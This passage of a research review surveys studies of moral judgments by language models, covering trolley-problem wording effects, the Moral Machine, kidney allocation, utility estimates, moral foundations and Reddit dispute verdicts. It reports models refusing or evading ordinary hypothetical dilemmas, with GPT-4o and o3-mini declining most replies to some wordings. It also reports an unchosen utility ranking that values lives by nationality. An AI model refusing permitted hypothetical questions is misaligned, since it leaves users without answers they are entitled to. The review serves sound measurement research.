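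*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found a similar division between clear and difficult cases. It tested 28 models, now far out of date, on scenarios with low or high moral ambiguity. Most models followed common sense in the clear cases and were very uncertain in the ambiguous ones. The sorting of scenarios did not depend on whether the models agreed, so it did not guarantee this result.

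### What reasoning changed

With reasoning on, the average number of matching pairs per scenario rose from 5.4 to 6.7 across the 21 contested scenarios, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

The change is uncertain. When Madur recalculated it on many random resamplings of the scenarios, the 95% interval for the change in alpha ran from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. A separate test on the number of matching pairs gave a p-value of 0.026, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. But the study makes about 20 such comparisons, so one or two results like this could easily be accidental. Madur notes that this one would not remain significant after correcting for this.

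Some of the increase would probably have appeared even if reasoning had no effect. The 21 contested scenarios split the models in a single round of answers, and a few of those splits were probably flukes. A second round would remove some of them and create new splits among the 79 unanimous cases. With reasoning on, four of the 79 gained a single dissenter. Across all the scenarios, the share of matching pairs rose only from about 90% to 91%. Running the models a second time without reasoning would show how much of the change on the contested cases was chance.

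Reasoning also changed the models by different amounts. Madur counted how often each model's verdict and its self-chosen ethical label changed:

| Model | Average reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Ethical label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

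Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning amount to a sentence or two, while Qwen's 2,639 would fill several pages. Because the models reasoned at such different lengths, the table can't show which model's verdicts are most sensitive to reasoning.

In every model, the label changed more often than the verdict. This may be due more to unstable labels than to changes in reasoning. When Madur repeated a question with the same settings, the label still changed in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode.

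Reasoning hardly changed the overall mix of labels. "Utilitarian" and "deontological" made up at least three quarters of each model's choices. Gemini chose "utilitarian" about 59% of the time with or without reasoning. GPT-5.5's most common label was "deontological", at 41% without reasoning and 43% with it. DeepSeek's most common label changed from "deontological" (46%, against 43% for "utilitarian") to "utilitarian" (48%, against 47%), but shifts of this size are within the margin of error.

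The labels may not describe the reasoning either. Madur searched the reasoning text for words typical of each framework, such as "greatest good" or "duty". For Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, the framework whose words appeared most often matched the label at least 90% of the time. For GPT-5.5, it matched in 58% of the texts that contained such words. Only 25 of Claude's 286 texts contained any, too few to conclude much about Claude.

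Reasoning may also have made verdicts more consistent between versions of the same case. Of the ten cases that varied a person's characteristics, DeepSeek gave mixed verdicts on three without reasoning and one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one, and Claude and Gemini stayed at one. These differences are small, and a mixed verdict can be justified. DeepSeek excused theft by a parent whose children had not eaten for two days but not by a well-off professional who didn't pay, and most people would see a moral difference between the two.

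### When a refusal looks like a moral view

Two models can appear to disagree because one of them won't answer. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by asking each model two questions 1,000 times. The first began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of deaths. The second asked, in the same format, whether to push the person off the footbridge.

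The reasoning model answered yes to pulling the lever 99% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. It answered yes to pushing the person 40% of the time, while GPT-4o never did. Pfeffer and colleagues called this a "utilitarian turn" and asked whether more logical models might be more easily swayed by utilitarian calculations. They noted that they had not tested other wordings.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, did try them. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two other reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. One new version described the scenario in full instead of naming it. Another replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table gives the percentage of yes answers, from 100 replies to each version:

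| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: "permissible" | Push: original | Push: described | Push: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

On the original lever question, GPT-4o answered yes 14 times and no 17 times. In the other 69 replies, it refused or discussed the dilemma without choosing. With either new wording, it almost always said yes, like the other three models, so the apparent moral difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappeared. A model did not need reasoning to say yes, since GPT-4o-mini did so every time.

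Himmelreich concludes that the phrase "Should I" triggered the refusals by making the question look like a request for advice. His results suggest this only partly explains them. The version that describes the scenario also asks "Should I pull the lever?", yet GPT-4o said yes every time. When he changed only "I" to "you" in the original question, GPT-4o stopped evading it but said no in 59 of 100 replies. So it also matters whether the question describes the dilemma or merely names it, and some of GPT-4o's unusual answers were verdicts rather than refusals.

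The difference partly held in the footbridge dilemma. The reasoning models refused most often when the question only named the dilemma. For example, o3-mini refused in 86 of 100 replies to the original wording. When the question described the scene, o3-mini approved of the push 71% of the time and o3 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. But o3's approval fell to 9% when the question was about permissibility, so its view is hard to determine. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet firmly refused to push the stranger, although a substantial share of the human participants would have.

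The format of a question can also create agreement. On the lever question, at least, GPT-4o-mini seems to have been biased towards answering "yes", whichever outcome that meant. Its answers firmly favoured pulling the lever at first, but when Himmelreich reversed the question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, it still answered "yes" 91 times out of 100.

GPT-4o's answers to the original lever question also differed by date. On 5 March 2026, 30% of them were yes, but nine days later only 14% were, though the model version and the wording were the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model, such as its safety filters.

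All four of these models came from one company and are now old. The newer models in Madur's study were more consistent, each giving the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten reworded pairs. But Madur always asked for answers in the same detailed format, so that test could not show the effects of changing it.

### Memorised answers and new dilemmas

Madur warns that the models' unanimous verdicts on famous dilemmas may also partly reflect a consensus among philosophers that the models have memorised. If so, the models might not agree on a problem they have never seen.

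One way to check is to alter a familiar case so that the usual answer no longer fits. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short moral scenarios from published experiments and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a letter. They then compared people's ratings with those of several models. Positive ratings mean that an act is moral and negative ones that it is immoral:

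| Original | Altered version | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | ... on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers | Copying a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

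In the first two examples, people changed their minds but GPT-4o-mini hardly did. It seems to have responded more to the familiar wording than to the meaning. It did not ignore every change, though, since its rating moved more than people's did in the third example. Schröder and colleagues also found that models differed widely in their answers to the new items, as one would expect if their agreement on familiar items had depended on memorised material.

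This is good evidence that memorisation can affect moral ratings, but GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a more capable model might account for the mosquito. Some of the altered sentences are also odd enough that a model could treat them as typing errors and answer the question the writer seemed to intend.

For *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) wrote six new dilemmas, most with four possible answers, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2 and DeepSeek R1. The subjects included dangerous surgery on a very ill child and the protection of a refugee.

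All seven models chose the same answer to one dilemma, and six of the seven agreed on three others. The refugee dilemma split them five to one to one. Only a story about a starving outpost divided them almost evenly, with GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral choosing one answer and Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity choosing another. Across the six dilemmas, two models gave the same answer 67% of the time on average, compared with about 25% if they had picked at random from four options.

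Exact recall can't explain this agreement if the dilemmas were really new. But the models could still have recognised the type of problem, because the stories were built on classic conflicts such as sacrificing one person to save many. Some options may also have been much more attractive than others, in which case people would have agreed too, but the researchers did not give the dilemmas to people.

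Neuman and colleagues asked the models how much of their reasoning came from pre-training. The average estimate ranged from 55% to 73%, depending on the dilemma. As they acknowledge, a model cannot calculate this, so the figures are not evidence about where the agreement came from.

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models from six companies 27 trolley problems from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game in which millions of players had voted, which gave them human answers for comparison. They told each model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer. The models included OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and some were tested twice, with reasoning on and off.

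Every model pulled the lever in the original trolley problem, as did 73% of the players. The models also all chose to sacrifice themselves to save five people, which only 38% of the players did. They were evidently not just repeating the most popular choice, although a language model loses nothing by choosing self-sacrifice. The models disagreed on many of the stranger problems and were unanimous on 11 of the 27 overall.

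This fits the idea that models agree most on familiar cases, but the game's problems also differ in other ways. Many are jokes with no obvious moral answer, which might divide people too.

In Madur's results, however, the models split on a third of the trolley cases and on only one of the ten current controversies, which suggests that fame alone does not produce agreement. A famous problem has a ready answer only if the people who wrote about it agreed on one. Philosophers have argued about the footbridge for decades, so training data can support either verdict. Memorisation could therefore produce agreement on the lever and disagreement on the footbridge, so it is hard to rule out by comparing verdicts on famous cases alone.

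A better test would use current models and pairs of unpublished dilemmas that look alike but call for different answers. For example, one version of the trolley problem might say that the five people on the track are already dead. A model that had only memorised the original would still pull the lever and kill the one person on the other track. The researchers would need human answers to the same pairs and would have to keep writing new pairs. Madur has released the 100 scenarios and the models' replies, but cautions that models trained after 2026 may have seen them.

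## Rankings of lives and values, and whether they converge as models improve

A yes-or-no verdict shows which option a model chose, but not how much weight it gave each consideration. To work out a model's moral priorities, researchers vary the considerations over hundreds or thousands of choices. They have mainly used decisions about whose life to save, choices between pairs of outcomes, and questionnaires based on moral foundations theory. Some results suggest that models grow more alike as they improve, while others seem to show the opposite.

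### Whose life to save

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors: the species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status of the potential victims, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

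Researchers measure the influence of each factor with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in a group's chance of survival when that factor changes and the others vary at random. Suppose a model decides 100 crashes in which one group is young and the other elderly, and it saves the young group 75 times. The young group survives 75% of the time and the elderly group 25%, so the AMCE for age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A value of 0 would mean age made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean the model always saved the young. People's AMCE for age in the original experiment was about 0.5.

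*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on these scenarios. Many had AMCEs above 0.5 for both number and species, meaning they strongly preferred saving more lives and saving humans over pets. The exceptions were mostly small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the smaller group, for example, and the two smallest Llama models favoured pets.

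The models agreed much less on other factors. The table gives approximate AMCEs, with negative values for the opposite preference:

| | Humans over pets | Pedestrians over passengers | Fit over unfit people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | above 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | above 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

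Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers, while the other three models favoured pedestrians. Unlike people, all four leaned towards saving the less fit. These preferences can differ between models from the same company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians, and Gemini 1.5 Flash went from −0.7 to 0.7 on the same factor between two versions. A comparison of two companies can therefore depend on which versions a researcher picks.

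The models' preferences were often stronger than people's. An AMCE of 0.6 corresponds to saving the human in about 80% of choices between a human and a pet, and one above 0.9 to more than 95%. But the human figure is an average over millions of people who disagree, while each model's figure comes from that model alone, so one person with firm views could be as extreme as GPT-4.

In a later study, Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The measure was the distance *D* between a model's nine AMCEs and people's: the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It fell slowly as the number of parameters *S* rose:

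D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large was therefore about 21% closer to people on average, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. The distances also varied less among large models than among small ones. But size explained only half of the variation, and the sizes of the GPT and Claude models were third-party estimates.

### Who should get a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) presented models with similar trade-offs over who should receive a donated kidney, using cases that people had judged in earlier studies. The team, led from Penn State University, presented the work at a conference in June 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

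When two patients differed in only one respect, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. But GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependent family members, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer.

In a second experiment, each patient was young or old, drank rarely or often, and was healthy or in remission from skin cancer, which gives eight profiles and 28 pairs. The 289 human participants gave the most weight to age, while many of the models gave the most to drinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who drank rarely, whatever the patients' ages or health, and the DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People were more flexible and sometimes chose an old patient over a young one who drank often and was in remission.

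All the models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two profiles. Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed, because one profile was the best in every respect and another was the worst. The models differed in the middle of the ranking, where age and drinking conflicted.

A third set of cases, which included choices that had divided people in earlier research, gives stronger evidence that models share priorities. In several of those choices, most of the models picked the patient whom most people had rejected, so the models can't have agreed simply because the answer was obvious. The models tended to give more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to how long a patient had been waiting.

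The models also rarely varied their answers. In the first experiment, 17% of human responses went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of responses from the models listed. As with the Moral Machine, this compares many people with repeated answers from one model. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that an organisation would consult one model repeatedly. A hospital that did so would get the same answer nearly every time, even on cases that divide people.

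When the researchers let participants flip a coin, people did so much more often than any model. In a university announcement, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hadi Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin because they don't want to be the one who decides. If so, the difference may reflect attitudes to responsibility as much as uncertainty.

These priorities can change with a little training. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-14B on 3,960 human decisions, and its accuracy at predicting new ones rose from 58% to 77%.

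### Choices between outcomes

The Moral Machine and the kidney cases each cover one kind of decision. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure preferences over almost anything in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models, 18 open and five proprietary, and asked which state of the world each model preferred. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

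From these choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number that represents how much the model prefers it. They used a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit all of a model's choices.

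Each model then has a list of 500 average utilities, and cosine similarity measures how closely two models' lists match. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose model A gives three outcomes the utilities 1, 0 and −1, and model B gives them 0, 1 and −1. The products add up to 1 and each list has length √2, so the similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. Identical lists score 1, unrelated lists about 0 and opposite lists −1. Doubling all of one model's utilities does not change the similarity.

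Mazeika and colleagues ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Higher-scoring models had more similar utilities, and the pattern held across model families. The utilities of models with neighbouring scores also varied less as the scores rose. The researchers call this "utility convergence". They hypothesise that overlapping pre-training data is a likely cause, by analogy with the idea that capable models develop similar representations.

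The preferences were not always ones a developer would want, so if models are converging, they may be converging partly on priorities that nobody chose. The researchers fitted curves to GPT-4o's utilities for saving different numbers of lives in each country, and estimated that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. They note that a model's answer to a direct question may contradict such a preference.

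### Moral foundations in dilemmas and ratings

Two studies used moral foundations theory with six foundations: the usual five and liberty. Both call purity "sanctity".

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each moral foundation. Models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families chose actions based on care and fairness most often, and those based on sanctity and loyalty least often. When Neuman and colleagues asked models to rank the foundations, the models also put care and fairness at the top.

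The researchers call the models "remarkably homogeneous", but some of this agreement may come from how the dilemmas were written. They acknowledge that it was hard to write six equally attractive actions, and that care and fairness were better represented than sanctity. If the caring action was usually the most sensible one, people would probably have chosen it too, but the study did not collect human answers.

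The results also depended on the format. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity option from several actions, but it often agreed with the same kind of action when it appeared alone. Llama 3 70B showed the reverse pattern with authority, often choosing it from a list but rejecting it when asked about it separately. The two formats evidently measure somewhat different things.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked models to rate how wrong an act was instead of choosing what to do. The 21 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 116 short descriptions from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). One loyalty item, for example, describes an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same items in an earlier study.

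On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Kirgis then mapped the models using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of answers varies most. Models from the same company tended to be close together. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

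### Whether the results conflict

Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities converge with capability, while Kirgis writes that models differ from one another and from people, and that these differences grow with capability. The two studies did not measure the same thing:

| Study | Questions | Main measure | Evidence on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Pairs drawn from 500 outcomes | Similarity of utilities | Distance between models falls |
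| Jotautaitė and colleagues | 1,079 dilemmas with six options | Share of choices for each foundation | None |
| Kirgis | 116 acts rated for wrongness | Differences in ratings | Distance from people rises |

Models can move away from people and towards one another at the same time. Suppose people rate disloyal acts 2.4 on average, two companies' older models rate them 2.3 and 1.9, and the same companies' newer models rate them 1.5 and 1.4. Both companies' models have moved away from people, but the gap between them has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. Something like this may have happened in Kirgis's data, because the more capable models mostly moved in the same direction, towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority.

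Cosine similarity and principal component analysis also measure different things. The 500 outcomes probably include many pairs on which most models would agree, and these raise cosine similarity. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average answer, so it shows only the differences between models, however small. Two models could have a similarity of 0.95 and still appear at opposite ends of the map. Kirgis notes that the models broadly reproduced people's ranking of the foundations, but the map does not show this agreement.

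Part of the disagreement may be real. On Kirgis's map, the newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models had moved away from the human average, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI remained closer to it. The gap between the two groups could have widened as some companies' models improved. Testing this would require calculating the distances between models in Kirgis's data and checking whether they rise or fall with capability. Kirgis instead reports each model's distance from people, and cautions that the samples of questions and responses were small.

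The Moral Machine results raise a similar puzzle, since larger models came closer to people on that test. They may have done so by learning preferences that very weak models lack, such as saving the larger group. But GPT-4o, a newer model, was further from people than GPT-4, at a distance of 0.9 to 1.0 compared with 0.6 to 0.8. Preferring to save more lives and disapproving of disloyalty are also different values, so a model could match people on one but not the other.

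### How noise affects similarity

Models could also appear to converge because weaker ones answer more erratically. If a small model often picks an option at random, its estimated utilities won't resemble those of other models, even if its underlying preferences are typical.

The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from stable differences rather than chance. With reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the correlation a researcher observes is roughly

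r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂).

Suppose that the true correlation between every pair of models is 0.9:

| Pair of models | Reliabilities | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.36 |
| One weak, one strong | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Two strong models | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 |

Similarity seems to rise steeply with capability, although the models' real preferences are equally similar throughout. The formula also applies to cosine similarity if each model's utilities average zero.

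Mazeika and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect this effect. More capable models had more definite preferences, and they were less likely to prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Such cycles occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Repeating each question averages out some random variation, but it can't recover a preference that the model hardly expresses. A weak model that nearly always picks the first option will choose each outcome about half the time, so there is little preference to fit.

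Noise may also help explain why larger models came closer to people on the Moral Machine. A model that chose at random would have an AMCE of zero on every factor, and would be about 1.1 to 1.2 from people, based on the approximate human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give. Several small models were about that far away. Takemoto acknowledges that the smaller spread among large models could reflect either a shared moral profile or greater internal consistency.

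But noise can't explain everything, because random answers pull an AMCE towards zero without reversing it. Two small Gemma 2 models favoured saving fewer lives, with an AMCE of −0.4 based on 10,000 scenarios each. They can't simply have misread the task as choosing whom to kill, because they also favoured humans over pets. One of them was at a distance of 2.0 from human preferences, much further than random answers would be. Some weaker models therefore have systematically different preferences, or at least systematically different ways of answering.

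A researcher could separate the two explanations by splitting each model's choices in half and estimating its utilities from each half. The correlation between the two estimates would show how reliable they were, and the researcher could then use the formula to correct the similarities between models for noise. If the corrected similarities still rose with capability, the models' preferences really would be converging. Mazeika and colleagues base their convergence result on uncorrected similarities.

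### Whether the preferences are coherent

Utilities are most informative if they predict choices that the researchers did not test. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) checked this by changing some of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Each of 100 outcomes had seven versions, ranging from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. Models compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that preferred the original to some alternative should prefer an improved version to that alternative at least as much.

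Each combination of a ladder and an alternative gives a curve of seven win rates. The study's main score is the percentage of these curves that never fall from one step to the next. For example, a curve of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 0.5. The paper defines the score as the share of curves that pass, though Lazar's essay describes it as the share of violations.

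| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.5, base model | 10.1% | not tested |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the Mini version in both modes, so coherence did not clearly rise with size. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but not GLM-4.5. When the assistants compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they nearly always chose the better one, so the failures were not due to confusion about the ladders.

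However, a flat curve passes because it never falls, even though it shows little about whether the model is sensitive to improvements. Ajayi and colleagues describe Opus 4.6's average curves as notably flat. With reasoning on, 80% of its curves passed but only 58% showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. A flat curve can still be coherent, since a model should choose the alternative every time if it is far better than anything on the ladder.

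The base model may have the opposite problem, because the researchers calculated its choices from the probabilities it gave to each answer, which can produce many tiny dips that count as failures. Its curves mostly rose, and seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so a score of 10% is far above chance. The gap between the base model and the assistants may therefore exaggerate how much less coherent the base model is.

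Coherence also seemed to vary by subject. It was highest for ladders about life and species and lowest for those about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training data contains more disagreement about those two subjects, but only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

*Incoherent Values?* is compatible with the finding that more capable models have fewer cycles in their preferences, because a model can be consistent about a fixed set of outcomes and still respond erratically when someone alters them. But it does limit what utility convergence means, since two models could have similar utilities for the original 500 outcomes and disagree about slightly altered versions of them. Lazar cautions that the test is not meant to predict what models would choose in real situations.

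### Value surveys of newer models

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 models using questions based on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They report that advanced closed models cluster tightly, while smaller open ones scatter more. This would fit convergence, but the clusters appear on a two-dimensional map made with a method that preserves close neighbours better than overall distances. The paper's distance scores for closed models range from 0.54 for Doubao 1.5 to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with a tight cluster.

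The newest models appear in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026). The study put 42 questions about human nature, morality and the world to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The questions had 119 possible positions in total. For about half of these positions, either every model took the position every time or no model ever did. The models did not necessarily give the same answer to half of the questions, because positions that no model took also count as agreement.

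All the models described people as equal and interdependent, and the social and political order as unjust. They disagreed most about questions such as whether morality has a transcendent source and whether the group should come before the individual. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism. Models from the same two Chinese families had also voted together in all four of Madur's three-to-two splits.

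On a separate questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and interesting, the models' answers varied less than people's do. But Claude Opus 5, one of the two most capable models in the study, differed from most of the others and was close to the human average. The study included only two frontier models, too few to show whether similarity still rises with capability.

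## Judgments of everyday conflicts and across languages

People usually bring moral questions to a model as long, one-sided stories in which the important details aren't marked. Textbook vignettes such as the trolley problem are written so that some of those details already stand out. According to MINT's overview, Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o beat non-experts on four of five measures of moral competence when the cases were published vignettes. When the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Models might also agree with each other less on such cases.

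### Ten thousand disputes from Reddit

Users of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" describe a quarrel they were in, and readers decide who was at fault. Readers choose from five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is not enough information. The comment that readers score highest sets the official verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 of these posts to seven models, all of them now old, and asked for one of the five verdicts. Each model had its own habits. The last column shows how consistently a model judged the same posts when asked again, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

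| | Only the other party at fault | Only the narrator at fault | Consistency with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's official verdict | 76% | 17% | – |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | 0.37 |

Mistral mostly blamed neither party (39%) or both (36%). It seems to have judged whether anyone deserved the insult in the forum's name, which the forum's readers use to mean "at fault". Some of its disagreement with the other models was therefore over what the word means.

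MINT's overview reports that alpha between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34, but 0.34 is GPT-4's agreement with the forum. The highest alpha between two models was 0.33 (Claude Haiku and PaLM 2), and the lowest was −0.64 (Claude Haiku and Mistral). Of the 21 pairs, 14 had a negative alpha, and 11 of those included Llama 2 or Mistral. Among GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2, alpha ranged from 0.13 to 0.33. These four models agreed with themselves much more than with one another, so random variation can't explain most of their disagreement.

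The lowest alphas call for some caution. Given how often Claude Haiku and Mistral chose each verdict, the usual alpha for unordered categories could not fall below about −0.45, even if they had disagreed on every post. The researchers may have used a version that treats some verdicts as further apart than others, although the five verdicts have no natural order.

Raw agreement would be a poor substitute for alpha here. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 each blamed only the other party so often that their verdicts must have matched on at least 75% of the posts, but chance alone would produce about 77% agreement.

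### Different thresholds for blame

Two models can disagree on most verdicts and still agree about which behaviour is worse. Suppose that two models rank 100 disputes in exactly the same order, according to how badly the narrator behaved. The strict model blames the narrator in the worst 80, and the lenient one only in the worst 10:

| Disputes | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10 | Blames narrator | Blames narrator |
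| Next 70 | Blames narrator | Clears narrator |
| Mildest 20 | Clears narrator | Clears narrator |

The verdicts match on just 30 disputes, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.05 and an alpha of −0.41, even though the models differ only in their threshold for blame. Llama 2 and Claude Haiku, which blamed the narrator alone in 79% and 8% of posts, had a similar alpha of −0.43. They could therefore also have ranked the disputes alike, though their alpha doesn't prove that they did.

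Researchers could check whether a lenient model and a strict one rank disputes in the same order by counting the cases in which only the lenient model blames the narrator. If the rankings are identical, there should be none. Researchers could also ask each model to rate the narrator's blame from 1 to 10 and compare the orderings.

Newer models also differ in how readily they blame the narrator. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used the 1,000 posts from early 2025 that had most divided the forum's readers. GPT-4.1 held the narrator at least partly to blame in about 15% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 64%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini must therefore have disagreed about whether the narrator was to blame in nearly half of the posts, even if they ranked the posts similarly from least to most blameworthy.

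A difference in threshold matters to users, because someone asking whether to apologise would often get opposite answers from GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

### The models' pooled verdicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied seven models and conclude that the models together come close to the forum's consensus, even though they often disagree individually. The share of readers who blamed only the narrator rose with the number of models that did so, and the same was true of blaming only the other party. The steepest rise came between three and five models.

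This pattern could arise if the models rank the disputes similarly but differ in how bad behaviour must be before they blame the narrator. The number of models that blame the narrator would then work like a rating of how bad the behaviour was. But the pattern could also arise if the models ranked the disputes quite differently, as long as each had some tendency to agree with the readers, because their individual errors would partly cancel out.

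The result is also only a trend in averages, and does not show how often a majority of the models would reach the official verdict. A model that always blamed the other party would still match that verdict on 76% of the posts. Nor does the forum represent people in general. Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that Reddit's users are mostly young and tend to be male, liberal and well educated.

### How the question changes the verdict

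*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), a later study, found higher agreement among four larger models. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged 2,939 posts from early 2025. Any two models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of the posts, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.62. In Madur's study, about 90% of verdict pairs matched, but those models had only two verdicts to choose from.

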